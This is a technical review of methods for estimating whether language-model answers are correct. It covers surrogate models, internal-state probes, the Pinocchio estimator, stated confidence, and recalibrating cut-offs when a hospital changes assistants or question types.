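Stating confidence as a number in text loses information that the model's probabilities retain. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for a confidence figure between 0 and 100, then read the probability behind its yes-or-no verdict on the same actions. The probability's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets. Both measures came from the same model, so greater knowledge cannot explain the gain.

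Repeated sampling did badly on the closed agents because they produced the same call 94 to 96 per cent of the time. Its AUROC was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the surrogate's scores based on the likelihood of the values. Two open agents varied their calls more, and on those sampling did as well as the surrogate, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81. A customer can check how much an agent's calls vary by sending it a few dozen requests twice.

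None of the four scores worked in every case. When the request left out a required value, the verdict was close to chance, at 0.517. Teacher forcing sometimes ranked wrong actions above correct ones, because the surrogate gave a higher probability to a common but wrong value than to a correct, unusual one. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labeled actions to learn, for each kind of task, whether a high score suggests that an action is right or wrong. The surrogate needs no training, but combining its scores still requires some labels.

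Zhao and colleagues also showed the combined score to an agent after each step, so that it could change course. Success on tasks involving Linux commands rose from 40 to 52 per cent with the score, but only to 44 per cent with random numbers in its place. On AppWorld, success rose from 60 to 73 per cent with the score, and by practically the same amount with random numbers. Seeing any number seems to have made the AppWorld agent more careful, so its improvement is not strong evidence for the score.

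### Why some internal detectors transfer and others fail

Researchers can also read an open surrogate's internal states and train a small classifier, called a probe, to find signs of error in them. Studies appear to conflict on whether probes transfer between models.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of five open models. They trained the probes on long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet had used web search to label names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or not. On another model's text, a probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure. The detectors that Deng and colleagues trained on internal states failed on unfamiliar models. Their pilot study for CHORD also found this failure, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 for five pairs of models.

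The detectors in the two studies took different inputs. Let S be the model on which researchers train a detector D, let T be the model that wrote the answer, and let h_S(x) be the internal states of S as it processes a text x.

| Study | Input to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | h_S(T's answer) | Typically within 0.02–0.04 of the same-model figure |
| Deng and colleagues | h_T(T's answer) | 0.47–0.52 |

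In Obeso and colleagues' test, S processes text from an unfamiliar author, but the detector still receives the kind of numbers it was trained on. Deng and colleagues' test instead gives the detector numbers from a different network.

Both results can hold at once. If an engineer shuffled a model's internal units and rearranged its connections to match, the model would write exactly the same text as before. A detector that processes the text with its own network would give the same scores, but one that takes the model's internal states as input would receive them in the wrong order and could fail completely.

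Real models differ by much more than a shuffle. Deng and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 5,000 examples in two models' internal states. Only 3 to 11 per cent of the neighbours were the same in both models. About 0.2 per cent would match by chance, so the models organise examples in partly similar ways, but the similarity was too weak for the classifier to use. Features that described relations between tokens raised the overlap to 17–30 per cent and AUROC to 0.62–0.67.

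Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, used the same arrangement as Obeso and colleagues on TriviaQA. Their method adds a few trainable inputs to an otherwise fixed model, then reads its internal states. They built detectors on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Gemma 3 12B, and trained each detector on answers from the model it was built on. A detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But for any given model's answers, the best detector was typically the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B. As in Xiao and colleagues' tests, the judging model's ability seems to matter more than whether it wrote the answers.

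A customer can use this kind of detector on a closed assistant because it needs only the assistant's text, although both studies tested it on text from open models. The probes of Obeso and colleagues score individual details, so the customer would also have to decide how to combine several scores into one for the whole answer. In long answers, their best probes found only about 70 per cent of the fabricated details when they also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the sound ones. The labels also contain errors, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 per cent.

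Detectors may perform worse after a change of subject than after a change of model. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.63, and it was 0.53 when the third dataset was a medical exam. Obeso and colleagues did better on medical prompts that were not in the training data, with an AUROC of about 0.9 when the probe was used on its own model. Their training data covered many subjects, which may have helped, and they scored separate details of long answers instead of exam choices.

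### When both models are wrong

Shared errors can help or harm, depending on whether the surrogate is given the assistant's answer. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models whose successes and failures matched GPT-4's more closely tended to be better surrogates. This correlation with GPT-4 was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B. The surrogate's score depends only on the question, so the surrogate has to do poorly on the same questions as GPT-4.

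We can estimate how often the models failed together from their accuracy, 73.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 58.8 per cent for Llama 2 70B. If we treat the 12 datasets as one pool, a correlation of 0.39 implies roughly these shares of all questions:

| | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4 wrong | 7% | 19% |

Llama 2 was wrong on about 73 per cent of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 41 per cent. These shared failures are useful if Llama 2 was unsure, because its low confidence then warns the user about GPT-4's answer, but harmful if Llama 2 was confidently wrong. The correlation does not distinguish these cases or show how often the models chose the same wrong option.

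On another 7 per cent of questions, about a quarter of GPT-4's errors, Llama 2 was right and GPT-4 was wrong. The method of Shrivastava and colleagues gives GPT-4's wrong answer a higher confidence score on these questions when Llama 2's confidence in the right answer is higher. A surrogate that is shown GPT-4's answer could give it a low score instead.

Shared knowledge gaps are a problem for a surrogate that reads the answer, because it will tend to accept the same outdated dose as the assistant. Ashuach and colleagues found that two models usually succeed or fail on the same factual questions, which suggests that such gaps are common, though they too counted failures rather than identical wrong answers.

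How weak a surrogate can be depends on its task. Mixing in Llama 2 13B's confidence kept 66 per cent of the AUARC gain from the 70B version, since a smaller model can still detect that a question is hard. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B matched the 32B version to within 0.015 on teacher forcing, where the surrogate mostly compares values with a request it is given, but was up to 0.12 worse on the verdict. Cui and colleagues found that a 3B surrogate did better than a 1B or an 8B one, but only on one target and one dataset.

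The surrogate's size matters more when judging an answer requires factual knowledge. Obeso and colleagues' probes did better when built on larger models, and text from larger models was harder to judge. By the estimate above, GPT-4 was right and Llama 2 wrong on 22 per cent of the questions, so a surrogate with Llama 2's knowledge could give low confidence to many correct answers.

Using surrogates from different developers may reduce the overlap. Zhao and colleagues scored actions by how closely Qwen's and Gemma's verdicts agreed, and this score alone had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80. But models from different developers may have learned from many of the same documents, and they can also be misled by the same context. If a patient's record lists the wrong weight, the agent and every surrogate that reads the record may accept the same wrong dose. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit their claims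 to actions that a reader can judge from the context alone.

A hospital can check for shared errors by having the surrogate score a sample of the assistant's answers that pharmacists have marked wrong. If many of them get high scores, both models may lack the same knowledge. Adding the current guideline to the surrogate's prompt might then help more than adding another surrogate, because the surrogate could compare the dose with the guideline instead of relying on its training.

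## Results on closed commercial assistants

Most of the tests described so far used open models or older closed ones, such as GPT-4. Pinocchio, which Hayes and colleagues published in September 2026, comes closer to the hospital's situation. They trained it on answers from seven models and tested it on answers from thirteen others, five of which are closed, including GPT-6 Astra.

### How Pinocchio scores an answer

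Like the GCM, Pinocchio is a fine-tuned language model that reads a question and a single reply. The main version starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. The prompt contains the name of the benchmark (the set the question came from), the name of the model that answered, the question and the reply. It then asks whether the answer is correct. If z_yes and z_no are Pinocchio's logits for the two possible verdicts, the score is

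P(correct) = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_no) + e^(z_yes)).

Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "yes" gives 0.88.

Scoring takes about a tenth of a second. The software cuts each reply to 800 characters, or roughly 130 words. Doubling that limit hardly helped, but lowering it to 200 characters reduced AUROC from 0.863 to 0.790. The version that Hayes and colleagues released for general use has 0.8 billion weights and reads only text. It ranked answers as well as the larger version, and a hospital could run it on its own computers.

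Pinocchio's training data are 32,419 replies, most of them from the closed models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and the rest from Kimi 3 and Qwen3.5-397B. Strong models make few mistakes on ordinary tests, so Hayes and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which these models score between 20 and 80 per cent. Eleven of the 20 benchmarks use images, because even the best assistants misread charts and photographs. When Pinocchio had only 1,000 text examples to train on, adding the image questions raised its AUROC on text questions from 0.730 to 0.789.

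For 15 benchmarks, software labelled the replies by matching them against reference answers. GPT-5-mini graded the other five using written criteria. Refusals and empty replies counted as wrong, which may make the results look slightly better than they are, since a refusal is easy to recognise.

### Comparison with simpler scores

Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio with simpler scores on 1,953 answers to new questions.

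| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.644 | 0.009 |
| Length of the reply | 0.566 | 0.028 |
| Stated confidence and length combined | 0.649 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, without training | 0.532 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranks answers far better than the others, though several weak scores, including recalibrated stated confidence, have a lower ECE.

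The comparison has two limits. The answers apparently came from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, so the table does not show how well the strongest assistants state their confidence. Hayes and colleagues also used a simple method, sending the question and answer back and asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100. In Wang and Zhang's tests, asking for probabilities with each of five replies worked much better than asking once.

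Measures of agreement between replies did badly on these benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues sampled ten replies from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 700 hard questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 and the best network measure reached 0.553, while Pinocchio reached 0.811. Semantic entropy did about as badly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed assistant, with an AUROC of 0.489. The same software scored 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is unlikely. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model often repeats the same wrong reasoning in every reply, and that the NLI classifier, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, cannot compare answers several paragraphs long.

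### Thirteen models outside the training data

For the transfer test, Hayes and colleagues left the model's name out of the prompt and changed nothing else in Pinocchio.

| Target | Developer | Access | AUROC, Pinocchio | AUROC, reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | 0.863 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | Closed | 0.832 | 0.583 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 0.807 | 0.669 |
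| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.804 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 0.783 | 0.671 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral | Open | 0.828 | 0.642 |
| Devstral-2-24B | Mistral | Open | 0.826 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | Open | 0.825 | not given |
| OLMo-2-7B | Allen Institute for AI | Open | 0.825 | 0.585 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | DeepSeek | Open | 0.802 | 0.515 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Google | Open | 0.801 | 0.645 |
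| Olmo-3.1-32B | Allen Institute for AI | Open | 0.793 | 0.623 |
| Granite-4.1-30b | IBM | Open | 0.793 | 0.621 |

The average is 0.814, compared with 0.862 on new answers from the source models. Closed targets (0.82 on average) did no worse than open ones (0.81).

The Gemini results are the best evidence of transfer, because Pinocchio's training data included no answers from any Google model. Training on other models from the same developer did not guarantee a high score. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest score in the table, although two other Claude models supplied training data. GPT-6 Astra came out after Hayes and colleagues had trained Pinocchio, so this was a test on a new model. However, the test used only 380 answers, so the margin of error is at least ±0.04.

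Transfer depended heavily on the mix of source models. When Hayes and colleagues trained on the four strongest models alone, average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. Each step also added examples, but GPT-5-mini's answers enlarged the training set by less than a quarter, so the variety of mistakes probably mattered more than the number of examples. An estimator trained only on the best assistants may therefore transfer poorly.

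Hayes and colleagues report no calibration figures for the five closed targets. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.21 and 0.30 on four of the open targets before recalibration, and about 0.13 on new answers from the four strongest source models. A pharmacist should therefore not read Pinocchio's scores for GPT-6 Astra as probabilities.

### Weaker results within a single subject

Like BEACON, Pinocchio can raise its AUROC on pooled data by identifying which benchmark a question came from. The source models were right on 17 per cent of the questions in one benchmark and 88 per cent in another, and Pinocchio's prompt names the benchmark. Removing the names of the benchmark and the model from the prompt lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so most of the loss came from removing the benchmark name, and questions from nurses do not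 include a benchmark name.

Within single benchmarks, AUROC averaged 0.793. It was 0.958 on LiveBench, which mixes mathematics, coding and reasoning, but only 0.671 on chemistry questions and 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the chemistry questions, GPQA and a set of legal and financial questions, 17 to 22 per cent of the wrong answers received a score above 0.8. A reviewer who checked the lowest-scoring answers first would be unlikely to reach these errors.

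Hayes and colleagues also present a healthcare example with an AUROC of 0.898. It combines five benchmarks on chemistry, general science and factual recall, none of which consists of questions about patient care. Pinocchio's AUROC on the individual benchmarks was lower in the main test, ranging from 0.63 to 0.77. Much of the difference may come from Pinocchio telling the benchmarks apart. The example also uses 1,006 answers, while the main test set has 478 from these benchmarks, so it is unclear whether Pinocchio had seen some of the answers in training.

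In a stricter test that removes differences between benchmarks, Hayes and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some source models got right and others got wrong. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.726. A score based on the question alone would have an AUROC of 0.5, so Pinocchio does use information from the answers, though less than the headline figure suggests.

When Hayes and colleagues left some benchmarks out of training but kept others in similar subjects, AUROC on the omitted benchmarks was practically unchanged, at 0.875. It fell when they left out whole subject areas.

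### How well current assistants state their own confidence

Stated confidence is the obvious alternative to a trained estimator because it takes only one short request and needs no marked answers. On recent closed assistants, its performance ranges from nearly useless to about as good as Pinocchio's. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 0.851 in one set of results but 0.696 and 0.670 in two others. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it ranged from 0.659 to 0.809.

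The highest of these figures leave little room for improvement. The better of the study's two experience-based estimators raised AUROC from 0.851 to 0.860 on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.809 to 0.834 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pinocchio's 0.807 on Sonnet 4.6 lies inside the range for that model's own stated confidence, but the two were tested on different questions, so the figures don't show which is better. Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio only with reply length on the closed targets, so nobody yet knows whether it beats asking GPT-6 Astra how sure it is.

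Assistants also differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 closed models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. Some questions were about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They measured the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.188.

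Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 per cent of the time. It would have scored 0.143 if it had stated that figure as its confidence for every answer, so its actual confidence was some guide to which answers were right. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer and cheaper model, scored 0.367.

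*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found both overconfidence and underconfidence on questions about charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98 per cent but was right 84 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 stated 89 per cent and was right 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence of 98 per cent nearly matched its accuracy of 97 per cent, but it made too few errors for these averages to show much about whether its confidence drops when it is wrong.

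For a hospital, calibration matters most at high confidence, because those answers would go unchecked. Two assistants with the same ECE can therefore pose quite different risks. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 0.12 on logical proofs, but at the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was less than 0.01 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini.

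Phrases such as "it is likely" are harder to interpret than numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistent a model's replies were when it used each phrase. For GPT-5, predicting consistency from the phrase gave an average error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. A nurse who learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's replies on one subject could be misled on another. Pinocchio seems to depend little on such phrases, since removing them from every reply left its AUROC almost unchanged.

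### Reading the written reasoning

An assistant's explanation may contain more information than its final answer. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using GPQA and MedQA, a set of four-option medical licensing questions.

The assistant sees the question but not the options, and has to reason step by step before answering. Software divides each explanation into overlapping passages of 30 words. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each passage and each answer option into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then measures the distance D from the second-to-last passage to each option, averages the distances over four explanations, and picks the closest option. Its confidence in that option is

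e^(βD_closest) ÷ Σ e^(βD_option),

where the sum covers all the options and β is a number fitted on questions with known answers. It was about −25 for both assistants on MedQA and for Gemini on GPQA. With distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, the confidence is 0.69. If the distances are 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, it falls to 0.35, because the explanation does not clearly favour any option.

| Questions | Assistant | Answers scored | AUROC, explanation | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
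|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,272 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| MedQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,271 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 117 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The last two columns use different subsets of the questions, so small gaps mean little. Agreement is the share of replies that gave the most common answer, out of ten replies on MedQA and four on GPQA. Reading the explanation clearly helped with Gemini on MedQA, but for Claude on the same questions, asking for a confidence figure did at least as well. The GPQA result for Gemini is fragile because the researchers dropped 81 of the 198 questions for which they could not extract a short answer from every explanation.

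These figures also measure something slightly different from what the hospital needs. An answer counts as correct if the option closest to the explanation is correct, even if the assistant would have chosen a different one. A nurse's question also comes without a list of options. When another model proposed the candidate answers, AUROC for the explanation on MedQA was only about 0.68 for Gemini and 0.66 for Claude.

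Boubnovski Martell and colleagues emphasise a combined score. Its median AUROC was 0.78 across six pairings of assistant and benchmark, compared with 0.71 for agreement among eight replies. One of the score's three parts, coverage, measures how often the proposed answers include the correct one. In the researchers' description, a judge model needs the correct answer to calculate coverage. A hospital would not have that answer for a new question, so it could not calculate the combined score.

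The method uses an explanation that the prompt asks the assistant to include in its reply, so it could still work if the provider hides or summarises the assistant's internal reasoning. But the explanation has to be long enough to divide into passages and approach the answer gradually. On GPQA, using the last passage instead of the second-to-last picked the right option only about a fifth of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers think the last passage mostly reflects the answer the assistant has settled on, right or wrong. A summary that states its conclusion throughout might have the same problem, though they did not test one. They also sampled the explanations at a temperature of 0.7, which users of the newest assistants cannot set.

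In these tests they fitted β separately for each assistant and benchmark. The values on MedQA were similar, which suggests that one value might work for both assistants. In a related test on GPQA, however, β was −71 for Gemini and −7 for the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They did test transfer in the version where another model proposes the candidate answers. The median AUROC for the explanation was 0.696 in the setting used for fitting, 0.663 in other settings with the same benchmark and 0.659 on other benchmarks. The loss was modest, but the signal was not strong even in the setting used for fitting.

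### Practical obstacles with a closed service

A provider can change the model behind a service, its hidden instructions or its default settings without telling customers. Changing a setting alone can affect confidence. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.117 at standard reasoning effort and 0.141 at low effort. A hospital could detect such changes by keeping a few hundred questions with marked answers and asking them again every week. Pharmacists would only need to review answers whose meaning had changed.

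Built-in search and tools create a different problem, because the quality of an answer depends on material the estimator is not given. Sánchez gave agents from six developers 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. Claude Fable 5 answered 89 per cent correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 78 per cent when unrelated documents were mixed in. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85 to 68 per cent. The automatic grader made some errors, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the questions were the same in both conditions, so an estimator that uses only the question could not have predicted the drop. A hospital whose assistant searches its guidelines should also give the estimator the retrieved passages, and test it with them included.

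The more accurate an assistant is, the more answers people must check to find its errors. If the hospital's assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, pharmacists who check 60 randomly chosen answers a day will find about three errors a day and need more than a month to find 100. Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing difficult benchmarks, but errors on olympiad mathematics may not resemble occasional dosing errors. On the eight benchmarks where the source models were right at least 65 per cent of the time, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.724, well below its overall figure.

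Repeated queries cost far more when the assistant works as an agent. At the May 2026 prices that Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used, ten replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a MedQA question cost about 6 cents, or $18 a day for 300 questions. In Sánchez's test of agents with the full set of documents, each attempt by Claude Fable 5 cost more than 60 cents, so ten attempts at 300 such questions would cost around $1,900 a day. Pinocchio doesn't need repeated queries because it uses only the reply the hospital has already paid for.

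### Flagship models with no published transfer test

Among current flagships, only GPT-6 Astra appears to have a transfer result. There seems to be none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, xAI's Grok 4.6 or Meta's Muse Spark. Pinocchio's results on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 do not count as transfer, because Pinocchio was trained on those models' answers. The newest Anthropic models in its transfer test are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the newest Google assistant is Gemini 3.1 Pro.

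## Why a confidence cut-off may not carry over

Suppose the hospital's estimator is well calibrated on its current assistant, and the hospital accepts any answer that scores 0.90 or more. If the hospital changes assistants, the estimator may rank the new assistant's answers just as well, but answers that score 0.90 may now be right far more or far less than 90 per cent of the time. A difference in accuracy between the two assistants is enough to cause this.

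### What a change in accuracy does to the scores

Let x stand for all the estimator's inputs about an answer, such as the agreement between replies. Assume that the distribution of x among correct answers is the same for both models, and that the distribution of x among wrong answers is also the same for both. The models then differ only in accuracy, which is a for the source model and b for the target.

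The derivation is simplest in odds, meaning a probability divided by 1 minus that probability, so that 0.75 becomes 3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a source model's answer is correct are

[a ÷ (1 − a)] × [P(x | correct) ÷ P(x | wrong)].

For the target, b replaces a and the second factor stays the same. Therefore

target odds = k × source odds, where k = [b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)].

If accuracy rises from 60 to 85 per cent, the base odds rise from 1.5 to 5.67, a ratio k of 3.78. A score of 0.70 has odds of 2.33, and multiplying these by k gives 8.81, or a probability of 0.90. If accuracy falls from 85 to 60 per cent, we divide the odds by 3.78 instead.

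| Estimator's score | True probability, accuracy up from 60% to 85% | True probability, accuracy down from 85% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The multiplier is the same for every answer, so the order of the answers doesn't change. AUROC is also the same on both models, because it compares the scores of correct answers with those of wrong ones, and neither group's scores have changed.

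If the hospital moves to a more accurate assistant but keeps the old cut-off of 0.90, it accepts only answers whose true probability of being correct is at least 0.97. The pharmacists then waste time rechecking every answer that scores between 0.70 and 0.90, although those answers already meet the hospital's standard.

The reverse move, to lower accuracy, is dangerous. It could happen if the hospital chose a cheaper assistant or if a new ward asked harder questions. Suppose the assistant answers 300 questions a day, and the cut-off accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. At 85 per cent accuracy, the hospital accepts 204 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, a risk of 4 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, it accepts 144 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, a risk of 14 per cent. To ensure again that each accepted answer has a true probability of at least 0.90 of being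 correct, the hospital would have to raise the cut-off to 0.97.

Accuracy also affects which score looks better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares a model's token probabilities for the same answer in two prompt formats. The first format gave scores that were too high on average in all 20 settings, and the second gave scores that were too low in 18. The first format was better calibrated in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50 per cent, but in none where accuracy was below 50 per cent.

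### Why unlabelled answers are not enough

Real models rarely differ only in accuracy. A stronger assistant may no longer make the obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors look more like correct answers. Multiplying the odds by k would then score those errors too high.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that the difference in accuracy between two assistants does not determine how well confidence scores transfer between them. In an extreme case, both assistants are right half the time, and on each, half the answers score 0.75 and half score 0.25. On the first assistant, 75 per cent of the high-scoring answers and 25 per cent of the low-scoring ones are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. On the second, those percentages are reversed, so the scores differ from the actual accuracy by 0.50 on average.

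Without labels, the two assistants look identical. The safest choice is to give every answer a confidence of 0.50, which is wrong by 0.25 on both. Afrin and Shihab show that, for some such pairs, no method using only unlabelled target answers can keep the error below 0.25 on both. A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but only labelled answers can rule it out.

### Ways to repair the scores

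Every repair fits a function that converts the estimator's score s into a corrected probability. Let logit(s) be the log odds of s, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns log odds back into a probability.

| Repair | Corrected score | Rough number of target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base-accuracy adjustment | σ(logit(s) + ln k) | 100 |
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(s) ÷ T) | A few dozen |
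| Platt scaling | σ(A × logit(s) + B) | 100–200 |
| Spline calibration | A smooth curve made of several pieces | Several hundred |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | About 1,000 |

These numbers are estimates for planning, because the number of labels the hospital needs depends on the precision it wants and on how many of the labelled answers are wrong.

The base-accuracy adjustment needs only an estimate of b. If 85 of 100 randomly chosen answers are correct, the true accuracy probably lies between 78 and 92 per cent. With a source accuracy of 60 per cent, a score of 0.70 should then be adjusted to between 0.85 and 0.95. Software can also estimate b without labels. It corrects the scores using a guess for b, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This keeps the method zero-shot, but it relies entirely on the assumption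 that only accuracy has changed.

Temperature scaling divides the logit of each score by a number T, which spreads the scores out or pulls them together around 0.50. Sampling temperature also divides logits, but here the division changes only the scores. Temperature scaling is the wrong correction for a change in accuracy because it cannot move a score from one side of 0.50 to the other. In the example above, a T of 0.39 would correctly move 0.70 to 0.90, but it would also move 0.30 to 0.10, when the right value is 0.62.

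Platt scaling can both stretch and shift the scores. The base-accuracy adjustment is the special case that only shifts them, where A is 1 and B is ln k (1.33 in the example). At 85 per cent accuracy, 200 labels include only about 30 wrong answers, and their small number limits precision.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as the score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher-scoring group is less accurate than the one below it. For the ten answers in the first section, from J up to A, it estimates an accuracy of 0 for J and I, 0.50 for H and G, 0.67 for F, E and D, and 1 for C, B and A. A pharmacist should not take that 1 to mean that the next answer like A is certain to be right, because it rests on only three labels. A group with 90 per cent accuracy needs 100 labels to bring the standard error down to 3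 percentage points, so ten such groups need about 1,000.

Spline calibration joins a few simple curves at fixed points, so it avoids sudden jumps and needs fewer labels than a step function. Xiao and colleagues used about 700 labels to fit a smooth curve for TriviaQA.

Repairs that use labelled target answers are not strictly zero-shot. But Platt scaling with a positive A doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC measured afterwards still describes zero-shot transfer, while ECE does not. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties. On the ten answers, it raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90, but only because it was fitted to those same answers.

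The hospital would have to choose at random which answers to label. Its pharmacists already check the 60 lowest-scoring answers each day, but labels from those checks don't cover the answers above the cut-off, and they would make the assistant look less accurate than it is.

Even a few labels from the new task can help. Afrin and Shihab asked 13 language models to state the probability that an answer was correct, then tested whether corrections to those probabilities carried over between eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and coding. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task made the scores worse 9% of the time, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. The two methods differed in both formula and source of labels, so the comparison doesn't show that temperature scaling is the better formula. Each test also had only 24 answers, and the models were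 given a reference answer, which the hospital would not have.

The same study suggests that labels are better used for correcting the scores than for proving them wrong. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that uses the gap in accuracy to certify that a transferred correction has failed. Even with 1,024 labels, the test's power (its chance of detecting a failure) was 0.13.

### When the questions change

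A new kind of question can make confidence scores less reliable even if the hospital keeps the same assistant. Translation is a fairly clean test of this because researchers can ask the same questions in different languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points outside English, but the models' confidence fell by only 1.8 points. The researchers had set each model's cut-off to give 95 per cent accuracy in English, where it accepted 85 per cent of answers. Resetting the cut-off for each language gave 93.7 per cent accuracy with 50 labelled items, 94.7 per cent with 200 and 94.9 per cent with 500.

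This reduced coverage to 73 per cent overall and 60 per cent in Tamil, partly because the ranking had also become worse. Average AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.867, and adjusting a cut-off can't reverse that.

Training on more varied questions may help a cut-off carry over. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), estimators trained only on English questions had an AUROC of 0.729 and an ECE of 0.125 in other languages. With the same number of labels spread across the languages, AUROC rose only slightly, to 0.741, but ECE fell to 0.043.

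A cut-off set on one dataset can also be too strict to use on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied cut-offs set on MMLU to ARC, a set of school science questions that is also multiple choice. For one model, the MMLU cut-off accepted 28.8 per cent of the answers, compared with 69.5 per cent for a cut-off set on ARC itself. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the MMLU cut-offs accepted none. A cut-off moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA also accepted none, even with labelled TriviaQA examples added.

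The ranking can also fail. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (May 2026) trained logistic regression estimators on embeddings of about 1,000 labelled questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Nguyen compared them with two scores that need no training, on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

| Score | AUROC on MMLU-Pro | AUROC on TriviaQA |
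|---|---|---|
| Estimator trained on MMLU-Pro | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it can answer | 0.605 | 0.703 |

The trained estimator was almost as good as plain token probability on familiar questions but close to chance on new ones. Changing the model did not cause a similar drop. The estimator trained on Qwen's results had an AUROC of 0.663 to 0.675 on Llama and Mistral, about the same as the estimators trained on those two models' own results.

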